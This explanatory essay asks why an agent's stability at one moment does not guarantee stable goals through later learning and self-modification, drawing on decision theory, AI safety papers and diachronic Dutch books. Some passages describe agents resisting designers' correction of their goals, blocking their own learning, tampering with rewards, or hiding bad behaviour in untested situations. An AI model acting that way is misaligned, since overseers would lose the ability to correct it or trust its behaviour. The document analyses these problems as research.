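# Why stability at one moment does not imply stability over an agent's future learning and self-modification

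## What does it mean for an agent to be stable?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People, firms and chess programs are all agents in this sense. Theorists call an agent stable when it keeps pursuing the same goals while it learns, modifies itself or builds other agents to continue its work.

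Interest in the subject comes largely from AI safety, because a program with access to its own code could change itself far more deeply than a person can. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that it is already difficult to build an AI system that starts out with a desirable property, such as avoiding catastrophic harm to humans, and that the designer must also ensure the system will have no motive to remove that property later.

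An agent's goals may be quite different after a thousand changes, even if it has orderly preferences today, wants to keep them, and undergoes only changes that look acceptable. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Agents, updates and successors

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and subgoals because they serve other goals. A utility function represents final goals by assigning each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an action's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In the field's stock example, an agent's utility is the number of paperclips in existence. An action with an even chance of resulting in 300 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 150.

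An update is any change to an agent's beliefs, goals, policy (the rule that determines what it does given what it observes), parameters or code, whether or not the agent chose it. A self-modification is an update that the agent brings about by choice, including building a new agent. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), the agent chooses a pair (*ǎ*ₜ, *p*ₜ₊₁) at each time step *t*, where *ǎ*ₜ is its action in the world and *p*ₜ₊₁ is the name of the policy that will make the next choice. An agent that does not modify itself chooses the name of its current policy at every step.

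An agent's successor is the agent that exists after an update, and a trajectory is the sequence of agents that a series of updates produces. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) numbers all computer programs and defines a function Φ that maps each program's number to the number of the program that one step of self-modification turns it into. Starting from *x*₀, the trajectory is *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with *x*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*x*ₜ). Each program in the trajectory is fixed, and the agent changes when one program replaces another. Proving that *x*₀ is safe is therefore a different task from proving that every program in the trajectory is safe.

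Demski and colleagues draw the same distinction between an agent-moment, which is an agent at the instant of a single decision, and an agent-over-time, which is a collection of agent-moments that we group as one individual. Most of the good properties that theorists ascribe to agents belong to agent-moments.

### Coherence, reflective consistency and reflective stability

Coherence at a time is one of these properties. An agent has it when its beliefs and preferences at one moment fit together, so that no set of bets or trades offered then guarantees it a loss. For example, an agent is incoherent if it assigns a probability of 60 percent to rain tomorrow and 60 percent to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, so it spends $1.20 to collect one dollar.

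Philosophers call such a package of bets a Dutch book. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, points out that an agent with no prospect of meeting a clever bookmaker may have little reason to fix every incoherence. Even perfect coherence at one moment does not make an agent's values stable over time. An agent that valued only paperclips on Monday and only staples on Tuesday could be coherent on both days.

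An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve a successor of its own kind, and reflectively stable if it would approve *only* successors of its own kind. The second definition follows Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability*, which adds that an agent is always stable "in some regard". For example, an agent may insist that its successors share its goals but not care what hardware they run on.

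The literature uses the term satisficer for an agent that is content with, say, 100 paperclips. It accepts any action that brings the expected number of paperclips to at least 100, and has no preference among those actions. Such an agent could be offered two possible successors.

The first candidate is another satisficer with the same target. The agent expects this successor to produce 100 paperclips, so it approves, which makes it reflectively consistent. The other candidate is a maximiser, an agent that makes as many paperclips as it can. The satisficer expects at least 100 paperclips from the maximiser too, so it approves again. It is not reflectively stable, because it can, without any error of judgement, approve an update that removes its limited target.

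The satisficer's approval of the maximiser generalises beyond this example. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a maximiser could carry out any strategy a satisficer has for reaching its target. Where the two would choose differently, the maximiser's choice has the higher expected utility. If the strategy is complicated and self-modification is easy, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way for the satisficer to meet its target.

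Readers of the post objected that this depends on where the limit sits. Armstrong's satisficer limits *expected* utility, but one could instead cap the utility itself, so that the 101st paperclip is worth nothing. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 million paperclips has an expected yield of exactly 100, so Armstrong's satisficer will accept it, while the capped agent values it at a ten-thousandth of a paperclip. The capped agent therefore has a reason to reject a successor that would take such gambles. Armstrong replied that an agent with capped utility is already a maximiser of a bounded quantity, and he and his critic agreed that their remaining differences were about wording. His reply seems right, but part of the problem remains, because if an uncapped maximiser would make the first 100 paperclips just as surely, the capped agent has no reason to reject it as a successor.

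Satisficers can fail even the weaker condition. A commenter on the same post, BruceyB, described a satisficer named Sally who has a target of nine paperclips and enters a game show decided by a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down he offers 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, since that meets her target. Before the toss she therefore expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target, so remaining a satisficer is unacceptable by her own standard. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets the target.

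The case depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would not need to rewrite anything. For agents that choose move by move, the later post *not all non maximisers become maximisers* is right that satisficers are not reflectively consistent in general. But the agent with the target of 100 is reflectively consistent in ordinary circumstances, when a satisficing successor would reach the target.

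An agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause, is a better-known example of an agent that would choose to replace its own design. In Newcomb's Problem, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a small prize next to the box. The contents of the box are fixed by the time the agent chooses, so the agent takes both the box and the small prize, and finds the box empty. If it could modify itself before the prediction, it would become an agent that leaves the small prize behind. Demski and colleagues count this against the theory, because a decision theory that leads agents to abandon it is in some sense inconsistent.

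Calling an agent stable describes what it would keep, regardless of whether that is good. An agent that maximises paperclips is reflectively stable because it approves only successors that also maximise paperclips. Yudkowsky warns readers against shying away from the concept because they dislike this result.

Finally, whether one property persists usually depends on whether others do. Demski and colleagues say that a property "tiles" when an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time. They note that to argue that one desirable property tiles, a theorist usually has to rely on other features of the agent, which must then tile too. For example, an agent may keep its goals only because it checks its successors carefully. If a later version checks less carefully, that checking is no longer a sufficient reason to expect its goals to persist.

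### The inference from present to lasting stability

With these terms the tempting inference can take a definite shape:

1. The agent is stable now. Its beliefs and preferences cohere, and it would approve only successors that share its goals.
2. Each update passes a test at the time it occurs.
3. Therefore the agent stays near its original goals for good.

An update is admissible if it passes whatever test applies to it. The test may be the agent's own judgement, or it may be a gate. A gate is a procedure outside the agent, such as a review by engineers, that accepts or rejects each proposed update.

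The conclusion would follow by mathematical induction if every agent with the original goals and test always had a successor with exactly the same goals and test. Steps 1 and 2 do not establish that condition. They leave one gap between the present moment and the next step, and another between all the single steps and the whole sequence.

Step 1 describes what the agent would approve if it judged correctly. It doesn't cover updates the agent never chose, or whether the successor will be as the agent expects. The success of one update is also little evidence that the next will succeed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which concerns the software that surrounds an AI model and lets it act, gives a small proof of this using two cases that start out identical. In both, the agent's outputs on four tasks are 0, 0, 0, 1, and a first update changes them to 1, 0, 0,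 1. This update passes validation and raises the expected reward. The successor then proposes the same second modification in both cases, but the modification changes the outputs to 1, 1, 0, 1 in one case and changes nothing in the other.

No test of the starting agent could have distinguished the two cases, because applying the second modification directly to that agent has no effect in either. The proof is about further improvement rather than goals, and it works only because it puts almost no restriction on how an update takes effect. But the same reasoning applies to goals, so unless something limits what updates can do, facts about an agent and its first update do not determine the effect of the second.

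The test may also change along the way. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent at a given time as a bundle that includes the hypotheses it can represent, its rule for learning, and a layer that decides which edits to accept. If the agent can edit that layer, "each update passes its test" might be true of a hundred updates even if each one faced a different test. For example, once the satisficer has approved a maximiser, the maximiser judges what comes next by its own standards.

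The other gap remains even if the test never changes and every successor turns out exactly as predicted. A test applied to one change normally compares the new agent with the one just before it, while step 3 is about the distance from the original. If the test allows the paperclip target to rise by one per update, the target can go from 100 to 1,000 without any update failing. *Layered Mutability* (2026) forecasts a similar problem for AI agents that persist and modify themselves, with changes made in "ordinary, locally defensible ways that compound faster than current governance can track", though it describes the experiment behind this forecast as preliminary. Whatever the experiment shows, a limit on each step sets no fixed limit on the total, because small changes can add up to a large one. Limiting the total would take something more, such as a restoring force, meaning anything that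 reduces the drift already present instead of only limiting what the next update adds.

### Drift and ordinary learning

Drift is growing distance between an agent's present goals and its original ones. Most updates do not add to it. A paperclip maker may discover a cheaper source of wire, learn to bend the wire faster, or decide to build a factory. These changes would give it a better belief, a new skill or a new subgoal, but its final goal would still be to make paperclips. Bostrom argues that agents have reason to protect their goals, but he limits this claim to final goals because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns.

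An agent's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether its final goals have changed. The factory builder behaves very differently from its predecessor, though its final goals are the same. An agent whose target has risen from 100 to 1,000 will behave just as before as long as it has only enough wire for 50. A better test is to compare the successor with an imaginary agent that has the same knowledge and skills but the original final goals. If the two would choose differently in some situation, the successor's goals have changed. This test is hard to carry out because usually nobody can build the second agent.

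Stability is harder to judge when an agent is unsure what its goals are. Bostrom separates changes in our goals from changes in our beliefs about them, and suggests that people often seem relaxed about their values drifting because they do not know precisely what those values are. Someone who discovers at forty that she never cared about money may have corrected a mistaken belief about her goals. By contrast, Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to love the child for its own sake, though they do not particularly value that future child now or even like children. This person knowingly chooses to change a final goal.

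Whether such a change should be called drift, which suggests loss, depends on who is judging, and the judges often disagree. The original agent can judge by the goals it started with, and its designers can judge by what they meant to build. The later agent can also look back and judge for itself.

When designers give an agent the wrong goals, they would see a change of goals as a repair, while the original agent would see it as a loss. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, observes that a self-improving system can be expected to correct its mistakes about physics or poker as it gets better at understanding the world. A system that wants paperclips where its designers wanted human flourishing has no similar tendency to correct its goals, because by its own standards they aren't mistaken. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated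 Goal Evolution* (2024) accordingly treats controlled evolution of goals as a possible design aim, alongside keeping goals fixed. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes to bring the agent and its designers into agreement by building a system motivated to defer to human judgement. Such a system's original aim and its designers' wishes would both favour replacing its provisional settings with ones that people endorse on reflection.

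Of the three, the later agent is the least reliable judge of drift. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes what happens when someone revises their morality until it is fully self-consistent. They stop when they no longer feel any urge to change it, without comparing it to the values they began with. Because the later agent judges the change by its new values, the parent approves of having become a parent, and the maximiser that was once content with 100 paperclips approves of having become a maximiser, but neither's approval shows how far its values have moved.

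## Why would an agent preserve its own goals?

The best argument for lasting stability starts from the fact that an agent uses its current standards to decide whether to create a successor, even if the successor would judge its own goals by different standards. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to refuse a change if it foresees that the changed version of itself would make fewer of them. An agent with almost any other goal would have a similar reason.

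### The argument from present goals

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a superintelligent paperclip maximiser that considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will probably keep the goal it has.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with a person. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he knows he would kill people if he took the pill, so he refuses.

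In AI research, the argument that agents will preserve their goals goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, and that almost all of them will then protect this function from modification. *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009) explains the first step with a chess program that is also supposed to play checkers. When it has to choose between the games, it needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates the second step with a robot that values only chess. The robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

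Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. He prefers to say that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, and he calls this goal-content integrity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) illustrates this reason with a powerful agent that switches from wanting as many paperclips as possible to wanting as few as possible, which would probably result in fewer paperclips.

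Bostrom considers an agent's reason to preserve its goals more fundamental than its reason to survive. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine loses little when one copy is deleted, as long as some agent with its goals carries on. It loses a great deal if all the copies survive but their goals change.

The argument assumes that the agent understands what a change would do. *Preference stability* notes that less advanced agents may not know which modifications lead to which outcomes. Such an agent would choose an improvement that preserved its goals if it could recognise one, but it may not be able to.

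### From one change to every change

So far the argument concerns a single decision. To reach a conclusion about the whole trajectory, it has to apply again to each successor:

1. The first agent has goal *G*.
2. Any agent with goal *G* creates only successors with goal *G*.
3. Therefore every agent in the trajectory has goal *G*.

This is a valid induction. It also answers one worry about the simpler inference from present stability, that a successor might apply a different test from its predecessor's. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, the agent doesn't need a separate rule against changing its goals that its successors must also inherit. A successor that wants paperclips and understands how its code affects the world has the same reason to protect that goal as its predecessor had. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and radically alter their personalities.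 He suggests that the best way to track one of them over time might be by its final goals, since little else would stay the same.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses this reasoning against the view that all superintelligent systems humans might build would converge on a few goals. If they did converge, an agent with some other goal *G* that improved itself step by step would lose *G* even if it foresaw the loss and tried to prevent it. Armstrong finds this very unlikely, because agents and designers who suspected such a trend would do everything they could to stop it.

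His argument works well against a predictable pull towards particular goals. But he also asks why someone who doubts that designers can hit their target should expect goals to converge rather than diverge, since accidents and faulty implementation could scatter them more widely than anyone intended. He leaves that possibility open, and it is a more serious problem for the induction than a predictable pull. The second premise is about what agents *create*, but the argument from present goals supports only a claim about what they *try* to create. The premise also requires successors to have the same goal, whereas the strategy described in *Preference stability* is to create agents with similar utility functions, so small differences could add up.

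### The theorems of Everitt and colleagues

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which an agent that tries to preserve its goals will succeed. In its model, the agent takes an action at each time step and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. A utility function *u* assigns each history of actions and percepts a number between 0 and 1. The value of a future is the sum of these numbers, with each step weighted γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The best possible future scores 1 at every step, so if γ is 0.9, it is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

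Each action the agent takes also chooses either its next policy (policy modification) or its next utility function, *u*ₜ₊₁ (utility modification). Under utility modification, the agent's next version does whatever is best according to *u*ₜ₊₁. The two kinds of modification are closely related because every policy is the best one for some utility function, such as the function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate the agent's powers by letting it make essentially any modification at any time. They reason that if such an agent leaves its goals alone, an agent with fewer opportunities will too.

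The running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function *u*₁ is this reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

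Whether the agent types the command depends on which utility function it uses to score later events and which policy it assumes will choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three combinations of the two. In the notation used here, *Q* is the value of an action, E is an expected value, π is the agent's present policy, πₜ₊₁ is the policy it would have after the action, and *V*(π) is the value of what follows if π continues to choose the actions.

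- A hedonistic agent uses *Q* = E[*u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(π)]. It scores each future event with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses *Q* = E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*(π)]. It scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even if it has just replaced that policy.
- A realistic agent uses *Q* = E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*(πₜ₊₁)]. It also scores the future with its present utility function, and it takes into account that the new policy will be the one acting.

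Suppose γ is 0.9 and the chess agent expects an average reward of 0.5 per step as long as it plays well. With the constant utility function, it would have no reason to prefer any move over another, and would average only, say, 0.1.

| How the agent values the future | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of setting its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
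| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The realistic agent gets 1.4 by adding the 0.5 from one last good move to 0.9 × 1, the discounted value of careless play from then on.

The first two rows correspond to the two faulty designs. According to Theorem 14, always setting the utility function to 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent, because it achieves the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). From then on, the agent has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, its only goals are to survive with its new utility function and to stop anyone from restoring the old one.

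Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent, which doesn't account for self-modification when it values its actions. It assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification, so it is indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it with any other. As a result, it may damage its own circuits by accident. Even an agent with an accurate model of self-modification may make this mistake if it doesn't use that model when valuing its actions.

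Theorem 16, the main result, states that if a realistic agent's initial policy π₁ is optimal by its initial utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions as good as π₁'s by that function. In symbols, *Q*₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)) for every history *h* that the agent's own choices can lead to.

The proof is an induction like the informal one. Suppose that the policy at time *t* acts optimally by *u*₁, and that one possible successor would act worse than π₁ after some percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability, so choosing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping π₁. An optimal policy therefore never chooses it, so the next policy also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that policy.

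Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents do well by *u*₁ almost by definition, since that is what their value function measures. The theorem also shows that later policies, which the agent may have chosen freely from a vast range of alternatives, do equally well.

### All optimal policies, or only one

Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. But several actions can tie for the highest value, and nothing then determines which one the agent will take. For the ignorant chess agent, leaving itself alone has a value of 5, the highest available, but so does setting its utility to 1. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result is also true of ignorant agents, so it gives little protection.

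Hibbard dealt with ties by assuming that the agent modifies itself only when it has a strict incentive to do so. Theorem 16 does not need this assumption, because every harmful modification is strictly worse than making no modification. Only harmless modifications can tie for best, so the agent can break ties in any way. This guarantee is more useful for safety because it rules out bad outcomes, whereas Hibbard's result shows only that a good outcome is possible.

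Some harmless modifications are useful, such as rewriting a program to run faster without changing its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues chose not to penalise self-modification in the utility function, partly because it would be hard to write a penalty that spared only the beneficial changes.

But the theorem guarantees harmlessness only in histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy may act badly in situations that should never arise. For example, a successor of the chess agent might play to lose in any position that comes from an opening it never chooses. Comparing it in *every* situation with an agent that has the original goals would show that its goals had changed. The change would do no damage until an operator set up one of those positions and asked the successor to play on.

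The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent interfering with its percepts. A realistic chess agent won't replace its utility function with the constant 1, but it may tamper with the chess program to receive high rewards without winning. Its goal would still be reward, as it was at the start.

### What the agent has to be like

The theorem depends on four conditions:

- The agent optimises perfectly, so that its initial policy is the best one by *u*₁.
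- It correctly foresees what each modification will do.
- It judges the future by its present utility function.
- Its policy and utility function change only through its own choices.

Everitt and colleagues also require the agent's beliefs and utility function to be independent of modifications. This means that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not its goals, and that the agent gains no utility from having one goal instead of another.

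These assumptions remove most of the known reasons for an agent to change its goals deliberately. Bostrom lists four. First, other agents may be able to perceive its goals, and may offer better deals to an agent that values keeping its commitments for their own sake. Second, other agents may have preferences about its goals, which it could have reason to satisfy or frustrate. Third, it may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Fourth, it may discard a part of its utility function that takes many resources to store and almost never makes a difference. Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather accept a change that keeps some of its original goals than be destroyed.

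In the cases of bargaining, poverty and defeat, the agent reasons as Omohundro argues it should. It judges the change by its present goals and correctly concludes that giving up some or all of those goals will serve them best. The first premise of the induction is true in these cases, but the second is false. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) develops the case where others can observe an agent's utility function and the agent gains by changing it. Omohundro calls the exceptions rare and artificial. That seems right for an agent with no rivals, but an agent that regularly bargains with others of similar power might face them often.

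The model also defines self-modification narrowly, so ordinary learning doesn't count. A policy in the model is a function from the agent's *entire history* to an action. A chess program that always opens with the king's pawn until it has lost ten games, and then switches to the queen's pawn, follows a single policy throughout. So does a program that uses Q-learning, a standard method of estimating from rewards how good each action is in each situation. The program's behaviour in a given situation may change completely as the estimates improve, but the rule for updating them was part of its policy from the start.

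Theorem 16 doesn't apply to an agent whose learning rule would gradually lead it to neglect its original goal, because an initial policy containing such a rule isn't optimal by *u*₁. It is easy to miss that the theorem's first condition excludes this kind of drift by assumption.

A realistic agent may also try to stop its own learning. Some designers want an agent to start with a provisional utility function and revise it as it learns what people value. Everitt and colleagues warn that, if the revisions change the function by which the agent judges its future, a realistic agent will want to become one that no longer learns. Designers may also make an agent try unfamiliar actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. The agent may stop doing this because each trial lowers its expected utility.

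### Which conditions could a real agent meet?

The easiest condition to meet is that the agent judges by its present goals, since designers can build this in. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that always choose by their current reward function. Some of them take future changes to that function into account, and others ignore such changes. In one example, the initial reward function favours collecting rocks. The optimal agent that takes changes into account avoids both the user and the place where its reward function is stored, and keeps collecting rocks.

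That example also shows why designers might not want to meet the condition. If they made a mistake in *u*₁, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent that ignored future changes would have no motive to resist, but if it valued the future as the ignorant agent does, it would also be indifferent to changes that ruined it.

Whether an agent has reason to preserve its goals depends on what those goals are. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines goals that give an agent no incentive to prevent updates to them. Such a goal is recursively corrigible if any agents it creates an incentive to build also have recursively corrigible goals. This is the same kind of induction, except that successors inherit a willingness to accept updates, while the content of the goal can change.

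It is harder for a real agent to foresee what its modifications will do. In the model, an agent picks its next policy by name and knows exactly which policy the name refers to. Everitt and colleagues regard this as a simplification and say that an agent should ideally have to learn what its modifications do. A real agent could foresee the effects of simple changes, such as copying itself unaltered to another computer.

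An agent could also refuse any change whose effects it can't establish. The Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, carries out a rewrite only after proving that doing so now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates his theorem that every such rewrite is globally optimal by the machine's utility function. This result is only as reliable as the axioms behind the proofs, and the machine must reject any good change it can't prove is good.

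An agent could partly meet the condition that it changes only by its own choice, because error correction can make accidental changes to a digitally stored goal very rare. But developers routinely retrain AI systems, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave out the possibility that someone else changes the agent.

No agent in a complicated environment can optimise perfectly, since it would have to find the best response to every possible history. The theorem doesn't show that an agent that comes close would keep its goals nearly intact, because the proof relies on the agent rejecting every successor that is even slightly worse. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* finds that the guarantee fails for agents that optimise imperfectly.

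## Does coherence at each moment require coherence over time?

The theorem on goal preservation covers only agents that optimise perfectly and change only by choice. An argument from coherence might cover more agents. Incoherence at a single moment exposes an agent to guaranteed losses. If changing goals did too, then perhaps a fully coherent agent's goals could not change, and its coherence today would be evidence about its goals next year.

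### Paying twice for nothing

Suppose an agent owns a crate of staples. On Monday it would rather have paperclips, so it pays a trader $1 to swap them for a crate of paperclips. Overnight its preference reverses, and on Tuesday it pays another dollar to swap back. It now has the crate it started with and $2 less. Theorists call such a series of trades a money pump, because the trader can repeat it as long as the preference keeps switching.

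The best-known money pumps work on agents whose preferences are inconsistent at a single moment. An agent that prefers paperclips to staples, staples to pins and pins to paperclips will pay for each swap and end up with what it started with and less money. The agent with the crate of staples has consistent preferences on Monday and consistent preferences on Tuesday. No set of trades offered on either day alone would guarantee it a loss, and it loses only because of how its trades on the two days combine.

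### The same loss with beliefs

Beliefs that change in the wrong way can also lead to a sure loss. Paul Teller published the first proof of this in 1973 and credited the idea to his fellow philosopher David Lewis. The proof concerns conditionalisation, the rule that when an agent learns *E*, its new probability for any claim *H* should equal its old probability for *H* given *E*. In symbols, *P*₁(*H*) = *P*₀(*H* | *E*).

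Say that *H* is rain tomorrow and *E* is a fall in the barometer tonight. The agent gives *E* a probability of 0.5, and gives *H* a probability of 0.6 given *E*. Conditionalisation would take it to 0.6 if the barometer fell, but this agent will move to 0.8. A bookmaker who knows this can offer it three bets, each of which the agent considers fair at the time:

- Before anyone reads the barometer, he buys a ticket from the agent for $0.60. The ticket pays $1 if it rains, but if the barometer doesn't fall he returns the ticket and gets his money back.
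- At the same time he offers an even bet on the barometer, in which the agent wins $0.10 if it falls and loses $0.10 if it doesn't.
- If the barometer falls, he sells the ticket back to the agent for $0.80.

| | Barometer falls | Barometer doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sells the ticket | +0.60 | 0 |
| Agent buys it back | −0.80 | 0 |
| Even bet on the barometer | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

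The weather makes no difference, because the agent has its ticket back before it either rains or stays dry. The same method works for other numbers. Suppose the agent gives *E* probability *p*, and on learning *E* will move to *r* when it should move to a lower number *q*. The bookmaker can then guarantee that the agent loses *p*(*r* − *q*), which here is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If *r* is lower than *q*, he reverses the bets.

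But the bookmaker has to know which way the agent will go wrong. If the agent's probability for rain fell to 0.4, he would have paid 60 cents for a ticket that the agent would buy back for only 40. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* therefore limits the result to agents that update by a rule specified in advance. An agent that picks new probabilities after learning *E* faces no sure loss, however it picks them. This seriously limits what the argument can establish about lasting stability, since accidents and other people's interventions rarely follow a rule that the agent had already adopted.

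### Planning around a change of mind

The agent with the staples could have avoided its loss by looking ahead. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked how people should plan if they can foresee that they will later want to abandon the plan. Suppose a saver values money at its full amount if she can have it at once, and at half if she has to wait at all. She can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Today these are worth $50 and $55 to her, so she plans to wait for the $110. On day 30 they are worth $100 and $55, so she takes the $100.

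She used the same rule throughout. Her preference between the two payments reversed because the rule refers to the present time, which had changed. An agent can therefore come to disagree with its earlier self without changing the rule it uses to weigh outcomes.

Economists call a planner naive if she follows the plan that looks best today and assumes she will stick to it. A sophisticated planner predicts what she will actually do. Strotz wrote that she can then either choose the best plan among those she will carry out or bind herself in advance, for example by paying a bank up to $5 today to hold the money until day 31.

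A sophisticated agent with a crate of staples would refuse Monday's trade because it would foresee wanting the staples back. It would keep both the crate and its $2. Its goals would still change overnight by just as much. Avoiding this money pump takes foresight, which an agent can have without constant goals.

Foresight doesn't protect the agent from every trader, however. Suppose it has the paperclips it wants on Monday, and a trader announces that on Tuesday he will offer it staples in exchange for the paperclips and $1. The agent knows it will accept. The trader then offers to stay away on Tuesday if the agent pays him $1 today. The agent will lose a dollar either way, but paying now lets it keep the paperclips, so it pays. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept the paperclips *and* the dollar, which it would prefer on either day to having the paperclips alone.

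Philosophers call this pattern diachronic tragedy, meaning tragedy across time (Hedden, *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, 2013). The agent foresees the bad result and brings it about anyway, one reasonable step at a time. It is hard to say where the agent went wrong. On Monday it could not choose to refuse both offers, because the decision about the second offer came later.

So an agent whose preferences shift would benefit from keeping them steady. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to watch one episode of a television programme in her coffee break, but then prefers to watch another. She would do better by her own standards if she resisted without paying for a device to stop her. But an agent may lack steady preferences even if it would benefit from them, just as the viewer may fail to resist.

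Whether she should want to bind herself also depends on why the preference will change. Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* discusses economists' search for a single rule for choosing when one expects one's preferences to change. He gives one example in which new beliefs change a preference and another in which the preference itself changes. He describes two scenarios that fit each example, and finds that different strategies seem reasonable in them. In a simpler case, a young woman expects to prefer a quiet life at sixty. She might leave the decision to her older self if she thinks she will have learned something by then, but bind herself now if she thinks she will only be tired. The dates, options and preferences could be the same in both versions.

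### What does a sure loss prove?

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used losses like those in the barometer case to argue for a strong principle called Reflection, which requires agents to defer to the beliefs they expect to have later. In symbols, *P*₀(*H* | *P*₁(*H*) = *r*) = *r*. If someone is certain that by tomorrow morning she will be 80 percent confident of rain, she should be 80 percent confident already.

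This is good advice for a person who expects to learn more and to reason well about it, but poor advice for Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. If he expected the song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, Reflection would require him to believe this before he set sail. Van Fraassen (1995) later noted that his critics' examples mostly resembled this story, and he defended a more general form of the principle with an argument that doesn't rely on Dutch books.

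Ordinary forgetting raises the same difficulty. Suppose a man who has just eaten porridge is certain that he did, but expects to be only 50 percent confident of it in a year. A bookmaker could sell him a ticket for 99 cents now that pays $1 if he ate porridge today, then buy it back for 50 cents next year. The man would lose 49 cents for sure, though few people would call him irrational for expecting to forget a breakfast.

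Reflection also has no obvious counterpart for goals. An agent has reason to trust its later beliefs because it will probably know more by then. Gandhi knows that he would want to kill people if he took the pill, but this gives him no reason to want to kill people now. An agent that is unsure what its goals are could defer to what it later learns about them, but it would then be deferring to a change in its beliefs.

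In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen gave a more general reason to doubt that losses across time reveal irrationality. The same trick works against two people who disagree. Suppose a wife thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and her husband thinks it is 0.8. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains from her for 60 cents and sell it to him for 80. The couple lose 20 cents between them whatever the weather. If they share a bank account, they have a practical reason to talk before they bet, but nobody would conclude that one of them must be irrational. It isn't clear why the same loss should show irrationality when the two bettors are one person at different times.

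Christensen's comparison is about beliefs, but it seems even stronger for goals. In the money pump, the $2 counts as a loss because the agent values dollars on both days. But it wants dollars on Monday to get paperclips, and on Tuesday to get staples. By Monday's standards, the second dollar was effectively lost when the preference switched, whether the agent then gave it to the trader or spent it on staples. Monday's agent therefore has reason to regret the change of goal, and the trader only makes the resulting loss easy to count.

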